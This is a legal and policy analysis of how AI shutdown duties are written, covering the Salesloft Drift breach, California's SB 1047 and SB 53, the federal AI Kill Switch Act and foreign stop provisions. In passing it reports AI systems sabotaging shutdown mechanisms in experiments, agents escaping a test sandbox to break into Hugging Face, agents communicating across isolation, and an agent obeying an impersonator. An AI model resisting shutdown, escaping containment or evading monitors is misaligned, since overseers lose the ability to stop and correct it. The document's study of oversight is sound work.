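# Writing Legally Precise Shutdown Requirements for Advanced AI Systems

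## What a legal shutdown requirement has to settle

A shutdown requirement is a legal duty to be able to halt an AI system, to halt it in stated circumstances, or both. Few such duties exist. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined forty AI laws, standards and company policies from several countries and found a binding stop requirement in seven of them. Only three of the seven apply to a system that is already running. The other four apply to something connected to the system, for example by suspending a service or revoking a customer's licence. More requirements may follow. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, was still in committee in late November.

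Large AI systems run across many computers at once, so they have no single off switch, though these texts usually assume one. As Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* put it in September 2026, there is "no single plug to pull". Working out what a law could demand instead requires knowing what the system consists of.

### The parts of a running AI system

A developer makes a model in a training run, a long computation on specialised processors that adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the outputs are useful. These numbers, called the model weights, are stored as files. Anyone with a copy can run the model, so halting one copy does not stop the others. The difficulty of a shutdown therefore depends heavily on where the copies are. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) rates shutdown as fairly simple while an AI system stays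 inside data centres, and as much harder once it has spread to personal computers.

Running the trained model to produce outputs is called inference, and it happens on inference servers. An output by itself changes nothing outside the model. When a model "sends an email," it only outputs a request, and a separate, conventional program with access to the mail account sends the message. A model connected to such a program is an agent. The program's access depends on credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys for an account or service.

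Perez concludes from this split that ordinary measures will stop the program because it is ordinary software. Revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection works whatever the model produces. Telling the model to stop is less dependable. In one set of experiments that Perez cites, with over 100,000 trials on thirteen models, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs in order to finish a task. Those situations were contrived, but in a benchmark of realistic, harmless ones, the rate of shutdown resistance was still about 16%. Both rates are too high for a law to rely on the model's cooperation.

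The remaining part is other companies. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), cloud firms rent out the machines for training and inference, model providers sell access to models, and other businesses build products on top. One firm may play several of these roles; OpenAI is a research lab, a model provider and the operator of a chatbot. But most deployments involve more than one firm, and *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out that each can generally see and control only the components it manages itself. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) adds that knowledge is also divided, because the developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how people will use it, while the business using it is in the opposite position.

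### One chat agent, several ways to turn it off

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to customers. In 2025 its owner, the sales-software firm Salesloft, ran it on cloud servers rented from Amazon. Salesloft's customers connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, Google and elsewhere through tokens, which are credentials that let one program use an account at another firm. An intruder copied those tokens and used them in August to take data from customers' Salesforce accounts. *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that Google's investigators knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. The case is useful because several companies then had to switch off the same ordinary product, and each could switch off only a part. It is not evidence about rogue models, since the agent itself did nothing wrong.

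Salesloft acted first, announcing on 20 August that it had revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce, as Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App* reported. The Drift chat agent kept running, and its links to other services stayed active. Eight days later, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruder also held tokens for Drift's email product, and told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Google revoked the affected tokens and disabled Drift's link to its Workspace office software, according to Mondaq's *Organizations Using the Salesloft Drift AI Chat Agent Must Check It*. Salesforce cut off Salesloft's main sales platform as a precaution, although nobody had found malicious activity there.

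On 5 September Salesloft took Drift itself offline, and the chat window disappeared from customers' websites. Notices in Salesloft's *Trust Center* show that this did not shut everything down. Salesloft had invalidated the tokens it managed centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with their own keys had to revoke those keys themselves, inside the other provider's application. Salesloft's other AI agents, which research sales prospects and personalise emails, had kept working while Salesforce was disconnected, using the data they had last received. While Drift was still officially offline, Salesloft warned that parts of it, switched on over a weekend for security tests, might send customers automatic notifications. Drift came back on 16 September with basic chat and reporting, and many outside connections followed later.

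If a law had required Salesloft to "shut down the system", Drift would have counted as shut down on 20 August under one reading and on 5 September under another. Under a strict reading, it would not have counted as shut down on either date, because customers held some of the keys. None of these steps recovered the data that the intruder had copied.

When an agent runs on a model rented from another firm, the business using the agent and the model provider can each shut down part of the system, but neither can stop all of it. If the business shuts down the server that runs the agent's program, the model remains available to its other users. If the provider stops responding to the program's requests, the program keeps running, and instructions it has already sent may still take effect. Even with a product built to stop agents, the operator has to choose how much to stop. Axios describes an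 "Agent Kill Switch" from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account.

Reed and colleagues would keep the business that uses the AI mainly responsible and add duties for others according to what each contributes and can prevent. A legislature could instead put the entire duty on the firm whose name is on the product and leave that firm to arrange the rest by contract. That rule would be simple to write, but Reed and colleagues object that it makes one party liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly holds that recording a business as the owner of a deployed system does not by itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control. For shutdown, the objection is practical as well as moral, because a fine will not give Salesloft access to a key that a customer manages at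 a third company.

### Three kinds of rule

Shutdown requirements come in three kinds. A law can require a firm to be able to stop its system, require the firm to use that ability when some event occurs, or give a public authority the power to order a stop. It is rarely clear from a headline about a "shutdown" which kind is meant.

A rule for American pipelines imposes both of the first two, a duty to have a shutdown capability and a duty to use it. According to the *Valve Rule Fact Sheet* from PHMSA, the federal pipeline regulator, operators of certain new or entirely replaced large pipelines must install valves that can seal off a ruptured section, "or alternative equivalent technologies". They must also close the valves as soon as practicable, and at most 30 minutes after identifying a rupture. Public powers vary in strength. Under American workplace-safety law, an inspector who finds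 an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order, for up to sixty days, where a lawsuit is impracticable. The AI Kill Switch Act would combine a capability duty with a public power.

Each kind can fail without the others. In February 2026 a man was caught at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston. Riders could have stopped it with the clearly marked button beside him, but for more than twenty minutes they walked past without pressing it, and he died ten days later. In June 2026 the problem was a missing capability. The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, but the company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

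Perez tried to measure which element is usually missing. Two language models from different laboratories coded some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, of which he kept 1,213. In about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In 632 cases a stop was possible but did not happen, and 506 of those lacked legal authority. For physical harms and for agents, the missing element was mostly technical capacity. The exact shares should be treated with caution because they depend on judging whether a stop that never happened was possible. The contrast between the two groups is still a good reason to write capability duties for agents in particular, since the power to order a stop does little if nobody can halt the system.

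### The questions a precise rule answers

Whichever kind a legislature chooses, the same questions come up.

1. What stops? It could be the training run, inference, the program, a credential or one customer's account. A firm can halt any of these and leave the rest running.

2. In what manner? Cutting the power to a chemical plant can set off the very release that operators feared, so plants shut down in a fixed order. An agent in the middle of its work leaves scheduled tasks and half-finished transactions behind.

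3. How fast, and counted from when? The pipeline limit runs from the moment the operator identifies the rupture. An operator that is slow to notice has not yet started the clock.

4. In what end state? The aim is a safe state, in which the halted system creates no unacceptable danger, including to those who depend on it. A missing chat window is a nuisance, whereas a hospital or a water utility may need a backup running before anything stops. The records have to survive too, and an abrupt power cut can corrupt them.

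5. On whose order, and on what evidence? The event or evidence that permits or requires a stop is the trigger. The order also needs authentication. In one case that Perez recounts, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

6. How does anyone prove that the system stopped, or that it would stop if called on? Salesloft hired an outside security firm, Mandiant, to validate its containment work. No shutdown law made it do so.

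7. When may operation resume, and who decides? Salesloft decided for itself. None of the forty instruments in Perez's survey gives a complete account of when operation may restart, of what a firm must preserve, or of how the parties should coordinate.

The answers constrain one another. A five-minute limit may rule out the orderly wind-down that the second answer requires, and having to gather strong evidence before any stop will use up some of the time the third allows.

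### Device rules and result rules

A rule can prescribe a device or a result. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter on safety rules for high-hazard industries, calls these "means" and "ends". For example, installing a particular type of valve is a means, while showing that everyone can leave a building within a set time is an end. Device rules give clear instructions and inspectors can check them easily, but they address the harm that worries the legislature less directly and leave little room for a better device. Result rules address the harm more directly and are more flexible, but compliance can be hard to monitor.

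For AI the trade-off is severe. "Fit every inference server with a remote cut-off" is a device rule, and an inspector could verify it in an afternoon. But it wouldn't keep the agent shut down if the agent's program could start again on another machine. "The agent takes no further action anywhere within ten minutes" is a result rule and much closer to what people want from a shutdown, but someone has to be able to observe every place the agent could act. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* explains more generally that a result rule needs a way of measuring the result, and that measurement gets hard when the problem is spread over many places.

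The two can be hard to distinguish. A rule that drivers must be able to see in the dark is close to a rule that cars must have lights, an example Mercatus Center researchers take from a 1988 American court case. The pipeline rule deliberately combines them. It specifies a valve, allows an equivalent where a remote site lacks power or reliable communications, and sets a time limit for both. The EU's AI Act also combines them. It calls for a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a safe state, but it sets no time limit and doesn't define that state.

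The National Academies chapter also describes two broader designs. A law can require firms to analyse their own risks and to write and follow a plan for managing them. This suits cases where results are hard to measure, but it depends on a regulator expert enough to judge the plans. Alternatively, a law can impose a general duty to avoid harm and penalise failure afterwards, which works poorly for catastrophes because a bankrupt firm cannot pay for the damage. A shutdown law could require a risk management plan to cover details that the legislature cannot foresee, but relying on penalties after the event would defeat its purpose of preventing harm.

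### Vague words and large penalties

Vagueness does more harm in a law with fines than in a statement of principles. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, but it does not define "shut down".

The regulated firm would complain about a lack of fair notice, the principle that people should be able to tell what the law demands before the state punishes them for not doing it. Result rules are more open to this complaint. The Mercatus Center notes that a firm under a design standard can be confident it complies once it has built the design, whereas agencies with performance standards do not always make clear what would satisfy them. A cautious firm facing a daily fine might cut off every customer, including those who depend on the service. A less cautious firm would choose the interpretation that was cheapest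 to follow. In Salesloft's position, it could have revoked one connection on 20 August and claimed it had complied.

The regulator also needs precision, because it can show a breach only against a standard. Before the valve rule, American pipeline operators already had to assess their risks and take preventive measures. PHMSA nevertheless judged that the potential consequences of major ruptures remained high "without an enforceable standard", and pointed to two accidents in which the response took 95 minutes and 18 hours. Under a duty to respond appropriately, either operator could have argued that it had done its best. The rule's limit of 30 minutes from identification of a rupture leaves much less room for that argument.

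Precise requirements also become outdated. Perez lists six places at which one can halt a running agent, from the model down to the power supply. He adds a seventh in a footnote because in July 2026 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another communicated through a shared store of software components, which was not on his list. A statute that named only those six places would have had the same gap, and amending it would take longer than adding a footnote.

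## What two American bills meant by "shutdown"

Two American bills were written to require developers of the largest AI models to be able to turn them off. California's SB 1047 passed the state legislature in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. The federal bill does not define "shutdown," although its drafters could have borrowed the definition in the final version of California's bill.

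### "Full shutdown" in SB 1047

In the final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a "full shutdown" means that three things all stop operating:

1. any training run for a covered model
2. the covered model itself, where a developer controls it
3. every derivative of the model that a developer controls

A covered model was generally one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million. Derivatives were copies of it, including exact copies and copies combined with other software. Before training began, the developer had to be able to "promptly enact" a full shutdown.

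The bill directly required developers only to be capable of a full shutdown. The duty to carry one out was indirect. Each developer had to write a safety protocol that described the conditions under which it would enact a full shutdown, and then implement the protocol as written. The developer therefore chose its own conditions, and the state attorney general could hold it to them. The only check on a developer setting a very high threshold was that a court judging whether it had taken reasonable care could compare its protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

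### How the definition changed

The legislature rewrote SB 1047's definition of "full shutdown" several times between March and August 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the March text, does not list "full shutdown" among the defined terms, but later explains it as a "kill switch". By early June the bill had a long definition with an exception, and in mid-June an Assembly committee proposed replacing it with a short list. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces both versions.

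| Version | What had to stop | Which copies |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024, as the Senate committee explained it | The model, all copies and all derivative models | Those on all computers and storage devices |
| Early June 2024 | The same | Those in the custody, control or possession of the original developer or a computing-cluster operator, rented machines included, with an exception for some licensed models |
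| Mid-June 2024 | "Any of" training, a covered model, and its derivatives | For derivatives, those the developer controls; for the model itself, no limit |
| August 2024 (final) | "All of" the same three | Those a developer controls |

According to the Senate committee, no developer that had released its weights could comply with the March version, because a developer has no access to other people's computers. The early June exception was meant to address this by excluding models under a licence that the licensor had not granted at its discretion and that the parties had not negotiated separately. This is a roundabout way to describe an open release, where anybody may download the model on standard terms. The California Chamber of Commerce rightly called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret".

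The mid-June list was easier to read but contained a worse mistake. It defined a full shutdown as stopping "any of" three things, so a developer that could only halt a training run could have claimed to comply. This was a natural reading. The European Audiovisual Observatory's mid-2024 summary of the bill joined the three items with "either" and "or". By August the legislature had changed "any" to "all".

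The Assembly committee also closed a loophole for copies. The earlier version of the bill counted an exact copy as a "derivative model" and exempted derivative models from most of its requirements. A developer could therefore have trained a model, copied it onto different hardware and run the copy without meeting those requirements.

The final text also has a mistake in its treatment of fine-tuning (training an existing model further on additional data), even though the legislature had been working on the definition for months. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative if the extra training used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. The cost condition was not in the June text. Read literally, it leaves out every copy fine-tuned for $10 million or less. Fine-tuning can be very cheap; the Assembly committee's analysis cited OpenAI's statement that a model's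 behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples. A developer's lawyer could have argued that such copies might keep running through a "full shutdown". The attorney general would have replied that a copy of a covered model is still a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it falls under the second item, and would probably have won.

### "Promptly", "cessation of operation" and "controlled"

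The April print, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), already used the word "promptly", and the final bill still doesn't define it as a number of hours or days. The drafters did set numeric deadlines for other duties, giving a developer 72 hours to report a safety incident and 30 days after first releasing a model to submit a compliance statement. The phrase "promptly enact" also leaves unclear when the period starts and ends. It could start when something goes wrong or when an executive decides to act, and "enact" could mean giving the order or completing the shutdown. A developer that needed two days to halt its servers in sequence could say that it had enacted the shutdown within a minute.

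"Cessation of operation" works well for a training run or an inference server. Storing a file on a disk is not operation, so the developer could keep the weights. The phrase does not specify how long the stop must last, and a model that stopped at noon and restarted at one would have ceased operation for that hour.

The definition is harder to apply to agents. A copy of the model combined with other software was a derivative, so an agent run by the developer would have had to stop, arguably along with the program around the model. If a customer's program sent requests to the developer's servers, it would not have been a derivative, because the customer held no copy of the model. After a full shutdown, that program could have kept running or switched to another company's model. The definition does not mention credentials or unfinished transactions.

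"Controlled by a developer" has no definition either. Its application varies with where the copy is:

- On servers that the developer rents, the developer can start and stop the model itself, so it almost certainly has control. The June text had covered rented machines expressly, and the final text dropped the words.
- A cloud firm may sell access to the model under a contract that lets the developer withdraw it. The developer then has a legal right and the cloud firm's engineers have the switch. Both sides could argue about this one. The earlier phrase, "custody, control, or possession", was wider, but it listed ways in which the developer or a cluster operator might hold the machines.
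- If the developer has published the weights, copies on other people's machines are outside its control.
- Stolen copies are outside it too. The theft could be a reportable safety incident, so the attorney general might learn within 72 hours of a copy that the shutdown duty did not reach.

The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described the duty as covering models that firms "directly control". The definition does not contain the word "directly". Including it would have largely settled the cloud-firm case in the developer's favour.

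### Computing clusters and critical infrastructure

SB 1047 put a second shutdown duty on operators of computing clusters. The bill defined a cluster as machines that were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, could be used to train AI, and had a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that rate, a cluster would need about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to identify the customer, assess whether it intended to train one, and have the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown of any resources" that trained or ran models under the customer's control.

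The provision would have covered some cases that the developer's duty missed. If a company had downloaded another firm's weights and run them on a very large rented cluster, the cluster's operator could have shut the model down. But the threshold was based on training, which takes much more computing power than running a model, so most users of downloaded weights would have stayed below it.

The wording also fits badly with the definition. A "full shutdown" applies to training runs and models, but the operator had to be able to enact one "of any resources", which are machines. In the March version, the capability was for use "in the event of an emergency". The final text omits those words and specifies no other occasion, so a cloud firm would have had to build the capability with no statutory guidance on when to use it.

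After June the legislature added a caveat about critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economy, health or safety. "When enacting a full shutdown", the developer had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting these systems. This was one of the few sentences in the bill about carrying out a shutdown. It required the developer to consider a hospital that depended on the model, but not to warn the hospital or arrange a backup. The bill also left unclear whether the caveat allowed delay. If a developer took a day to protect a water utility, it would cite the caveat in its defense, while the attorney general would point to the bill's word "promptly". The caveat did not apply to cluster operators, although cutting off a whole customer is a broader measure than stopping one model.

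Enforcement was weak before any harm occurred. The civil penalty for developers applied only to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. It was capped at 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just above the $100 million threshold. A developer that had no working shutdown capability but had not yet had an accident faced at most a court order to build one. Cluster operators faced a penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, which might have exposed a missing capability, but the bill did not require anyone to test the shutdown capability.

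### The dispute over open weights

Developers who publish their weights were the definition's most persistent critics. The Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill would discourage open release by making developers build shutdown capabilities "into their models" and holding them responsible for uses they could not foresee or block. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that its amendments let a developer put the capability in the hardware that trains or runs a model, and that the shutdown requirement did not cover derivatives outside the developer's control. It promised that downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch". Some of the alarm may have come from loose descriptions of the requirement. The European Audiovisual Observatory, for example, described it as a capability "for an AI model" to enact a shutdown, which suggests that the model would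 shut itself down.

The committee's answer resolves the complaint about shutdown, but it also means that a developer could publish a model's weights, turn off its own servers the next day and be in full compliance while thousands of copies ran elsewhere. SB 1047 addressed that danger at the point of release by barring a developer from making a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The Chamber's other complaint, about responsibility for what strangers do with a model, still largely applied to that provision.

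### The veto and what survived it

*SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) does not mention shutdown. Newsom objected to regulating models by their size and cost, which he thought could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He accepted that there was a problem to solve and said California could not wait for a catastrophe. The veto is therefore poor evidence that a shutdown duty is unworkable or politically impossible. It is relevant to the choice of threshold, and the federal bill uses the same $100 million threshold.

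State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53, a narrower bill about transparency, in 2025. That July, an Assembly committee proposed requiring large developers to state in their published safety protocols whether they could "promptly shut down copies" of models they owned and controlled. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes this as "a disclosure requirement only", so a developer without that ability could comply by saying so. The disclosures would have told the public which large developers could shut down their models, which is still hard to find out.

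Even this did not survive the Assembly amendments of 5 September, which the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) summarises. Newsom signed the recast bill on 29 September, making California the first state with a statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, the most advanced models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework on ten topics. Shutdown is not one of them, and the nearest is "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". However, a large developer must also comply with its own framework. If it chooses to write there that it can and will shut a model down in certain circumstances, it must do so until it changes the framework, which it may do by publishing the new version and a justification within 30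 days.

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. The Assembly committee compared that version with SB 53 and found that it included a safety protocol, whistleblower protections, independent audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The committee did not mention any duty to be able to shut a model down.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, went back to a mandatory capability. The text that Lieu's office published, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give the task to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Within 90 days of enactment, and every year after that, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to maintain the technical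 capability to:

1. stop inference
2. terminate users' access
3. suspend access for an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident or of a breach of law or the terms of service
4. "shut down such technology"

In writing the rule, the Secretary must consider a graduated framework for cases where there is evidence of a credible risk. The measures are throttling (slowing inference or reducing access or computing power), disabling a particular capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The backup measure improves on California's caveat because it names something a company could do for a hospital. But the bill only requires the Secretary to consider these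 points. The announcement of the bill, Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), lists the ability to "throttle" among the things companies must maintain, but under the bill's text a Secretary could leave it out of the rule.

The covered technology is an AI system whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. To be covered, a company must operate such a system, or one that incorporates it, and offer it to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. It and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. The Secretary would update both definitions by rule every year.

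The words "such technology" could refer to a particular model or to covered systems in general. If they refer to a particular model, the developer of a model released in January has no shutdown duty for it until the following January at the earliest, because the model has no revenue from the year before. If they refer to covered systems in general, a company that qualifies through its existing products must also be able to shut down its new ones. The second reading makes more sense for a safety law, but the first fits the grammar at least as well.

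A large software company that builds products on another company's model might also qualify, because it operates a system that "incorporates" covered technology. It could end its own users' access but could not shut down the model. The bill does not divide the four capabilities between the two firms.

### What "shut down" adds to "stop inference"

Courts try to interpret a statutory list so that each item adds something to the others. Stopping inference and ending users' access are separate items in the bill's list, so "shutting down" ought to mean something more. The bill's other provisions narrow the possible meanings without establishing which is correct.

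Deletion is the easiest meaning of "shut down" to rule out. A company that receives an emergency order must preserve the system's weights and its telemetry, the automatic records of what the system did. This duty applies only after an order, so the bill does not forbid a company to delete a system it stopped on its own initiative. But "shut down" presumably has one meaning throughout the bill, and that meaning cannot include destroying what a company under an order must keep.

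Duration is a better candidate, because the graduated list puts "suspending" just before "shutting down", which suggests that a shutdown lasts longer than a suspension. A shutdown might also cover the programs that turn a model's outputs into actions. That would fit the definition of an AI system, which includes software and other tools that operate autonomously by using AI.

The most serious uncertainty is whether "shut down" in the federal bill covers training. SB 1047 listed training first, but the federal bill does not name it, though one of the throttling measures, altering "compute allocation", might affect it. A company could argue that a system in training is not yet in service, so there is nothing to shut down. The Secretary could argue that "shut down" must include training, because otherwise it would add nothing to stopping inference and access. Even if it does, a training run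 that has so far used $60 million of computing power has not yet crossed the threshold.

The most defensible reading is that a shutdown halts everything the company runs for the system, including agent programs and further training, and keeps it halted until someone decides otherwise. A company's lawyers could defend a much narrower reading, in which the fourth capability is the first two used together for longer.

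The bill also sets no deadline for the shutdown, though an order could presumably contain one. After an order, the company must preserve the weights, notify users and confirm compliance "as soon as practicable", but that phrase doesn't apply to the shutdown itself. The bill doesn't require routine tests either. The Secretary must verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or another forensic review, but only after the company confirms that it has carried out an order. Unless the rule requires earlier tests, the switch might not be fully tested until an emergency.

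The binding rule is due within 90 days, while the agency's voluntary standards "for shutting down a covered technology" are due within 180. Companies could therefore have to maintain a shutdown capability for three months before the government published advice on how to shut the technology down.

One exception could matter more than the daily fines. A violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a late report, but it could also excuse a failed shutdown. If the Secretary ordered a shutdown, the mechanism failed because of a software fault, and the company repaired it on the 29th day, the company could argue that it owed nothing. A company that openly defied the order and ran its system for the same 29 days could owe up to $580 million, at $20 million a day.

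### Covered incidents and the breach of Hugging Face

The Secretary may issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The order takes effect at once. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, the request fails if no answer comes within five days, and the company may go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. There are four kinds of covered incident, all of them "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

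- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

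Only the second requires a minimum level of harm, so a customer-service agent that hid one trivial action from a monitor would meet the third. The first does not specify who must commit the sabotage, so an employee who deliberately pulled the wrong cable would meet it. The first also depends on the undefined term "shut down".

These definitions can be checked against a real incident from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. The breach began in a test involving an unreleased model. Lieu's office identifies the model as GPT-5.6 Sol and says it escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. The announcement presents the bill as a response to this and other incidents.

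OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have applied because the break-in grew out of a test the agents were taking part in, and the bill excludes red-teaming "or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions, but it does not define "other structured testing", so that kind of test need not take place in a controlled environment. There is also a policy argument that a developer may run demanding tests less often if it risks a federal order whenever one goes badly.

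The government could argue that "other structured testing" means only testing of the same general kind, which requires a controlled environment. Once the agents had left the sandbox, nobody controlled the environment, and Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of it. On this reading, the exclusion would cover only what happens inside the test. The sponsors clearly intended the bill to reach this case, although a court would give a press release little weight.

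The government's reading is better, because there is no reason for an exclusion meant to protect careful testing to cover a break-in at another company. The government would still have to show that the events fit one of the bill's types of incident. Lieu's office reports no deaths, no figure for damage and no shutdown instruction that the agents resisted. Whether the events count as concealment would depend on what the agents hid from OpenAI's monitoring. Loss of control looks closest, because the bill's example of a system that alters "safety restrictions" without authorisation describes an escape from a sandbox fairly well. But the definition begins with an unintended goal, and if the agents were still trying to complete the task OpenAI had set them, only their method was unintended.

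OpenAI offered the unreleased model to nobody and earned nothing from it. If "such technology" means the particular model, OpenAI was not a covered company with respect to it, and the bill would not have applied to the incident, for a reason unrelated to testing.

Better drafting could remove most of these doubts. SB 53 has a narrower exclusion. A model that deceives its developer to subvert controls can count as a critical safety incident unless it does so in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A test of hacking skill is not designed to elicit an escape, so the exclusion would not cover an escape during that test. The federal bill could go further and exclude only conduct that stays inside the test environment and affects no outside system. It could also say that unreleased models count and that an unintended method is enough.

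The announcement's other example fits the text less well. Lieu's office says that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" to shut down two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities, a reference to the June order that led Anthropic to withdraw them from everyone. The Secretary could have issued an emergency order only if one of those models had done something on the list, not merely because it was able to. Otherwise, the Commerce Department would have been left with its export law. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a supporter quoted in the announcement, describes the power as available when a system "poses a credible risk". In the text, credible risk is part of the graduated framework that the Secretary must consider for the capability rule, not a ground for an order.

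### The case for rulemaking, and the bill's status

In their announcement, Lieu and Moran argue for a switch and a clear federal power to use it. Lieu says that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, and that powerful systems can "resist human intervention". Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network adds that developers who can stop their agents will win customers and deploy those agents in higher-stakes markets. The announcement also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The announcement does not explain why a regulator should settle the details.

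The bill's structure suggests that this is because an annual rule can keep up with the technology, whereas a statutory definition stays the same until Congress amends it. When revising who and what is covered, the Secretary must consider the burden on small businesses, the capabilities of the systems and how companies make weights available. This partly addresses Newsom's objection to SB 1047, since he wanted rules that keep pace with the technology and feared that a fixed cost threshold would miss dangerous smaller models.

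That is a good reason to leave thresholds and technical methods to a rule, but a weaker reason to leave out the meaning of "shut down", because the basic choices, such as whether training has to stop, do not change from year to year. Ninety days is also very little time for an agency to make those choices. The California Legislature took about five months to get from a "kill switch" to a three-item definition, and that definition contained an error.

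H.R. 9917 was still in committee in late November 2026. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

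## Stop provisions in the EU, Korea, Vietnam, China and Britain

Some stop provisions are already law outside the United States. Most require a company to suspend or withdraw something once a danger appears. Only the EU's AI Act also requires a company to provide for a stop beforehand, and that duty does not apply yet.

Perez's survey of forty instruments is the most useful guide to these provisions, though its totals depend on what he counted. He included texts written mainly to govern AI systems or services. He left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that ban a kind of output, such as sexual deepfakes. He counted a text as a binding stop requirement if it empowered someone to order that a system or service be interrupted, or if it required someone to interrupt one or make interruption possible. He did not count cutting off a single user, because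 the system keeps running for everyone else.

Seven texts met this test. The EU's AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and the older of two Korean framework acts cover a system in operation. The newer Korean act, two sets of Chinese measures and California's AI Transparency Act cover only a service or its use. The Californian duty, which is far from an emergency stop, requires a provider to revoke a licence within 96 hours of discovering that the licensee has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as required.

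The share of seven in forty depends on debatable choices about what to count. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, all written to address the same problem, and counting them as one entry would make the share seven in twenty-eight. The newer Korean act counts only because an order to end a violation may in practice force a company to stop offering a system. The finding that three laws reach a running system is more reliable, but including the EU law is lenient because no public authority can use the stop it requires.

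### The EU's "stop" button

The EU AI Act requires a way to stop the system only for high-risk systems. This category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product. A model does not become high-risk just because it is powerful.

The duty falls on the provider, the firm that puts the system on the market or into service. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended to July 2026, requires the provider to supply the system so that human overseers can "intervene in the operation" of the system or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, assigns the overseers.

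The provider does not always have to build the stop. Article 14 allows oversight measures that the provider builds in "when technically feasible" and measures that it identifies for the deployer to implement. The provider must describe these measures in the technical documentation and the instructions for use. The stop might therefore consist only of an instruction in the manual for the deployer to disconnect a particular server.

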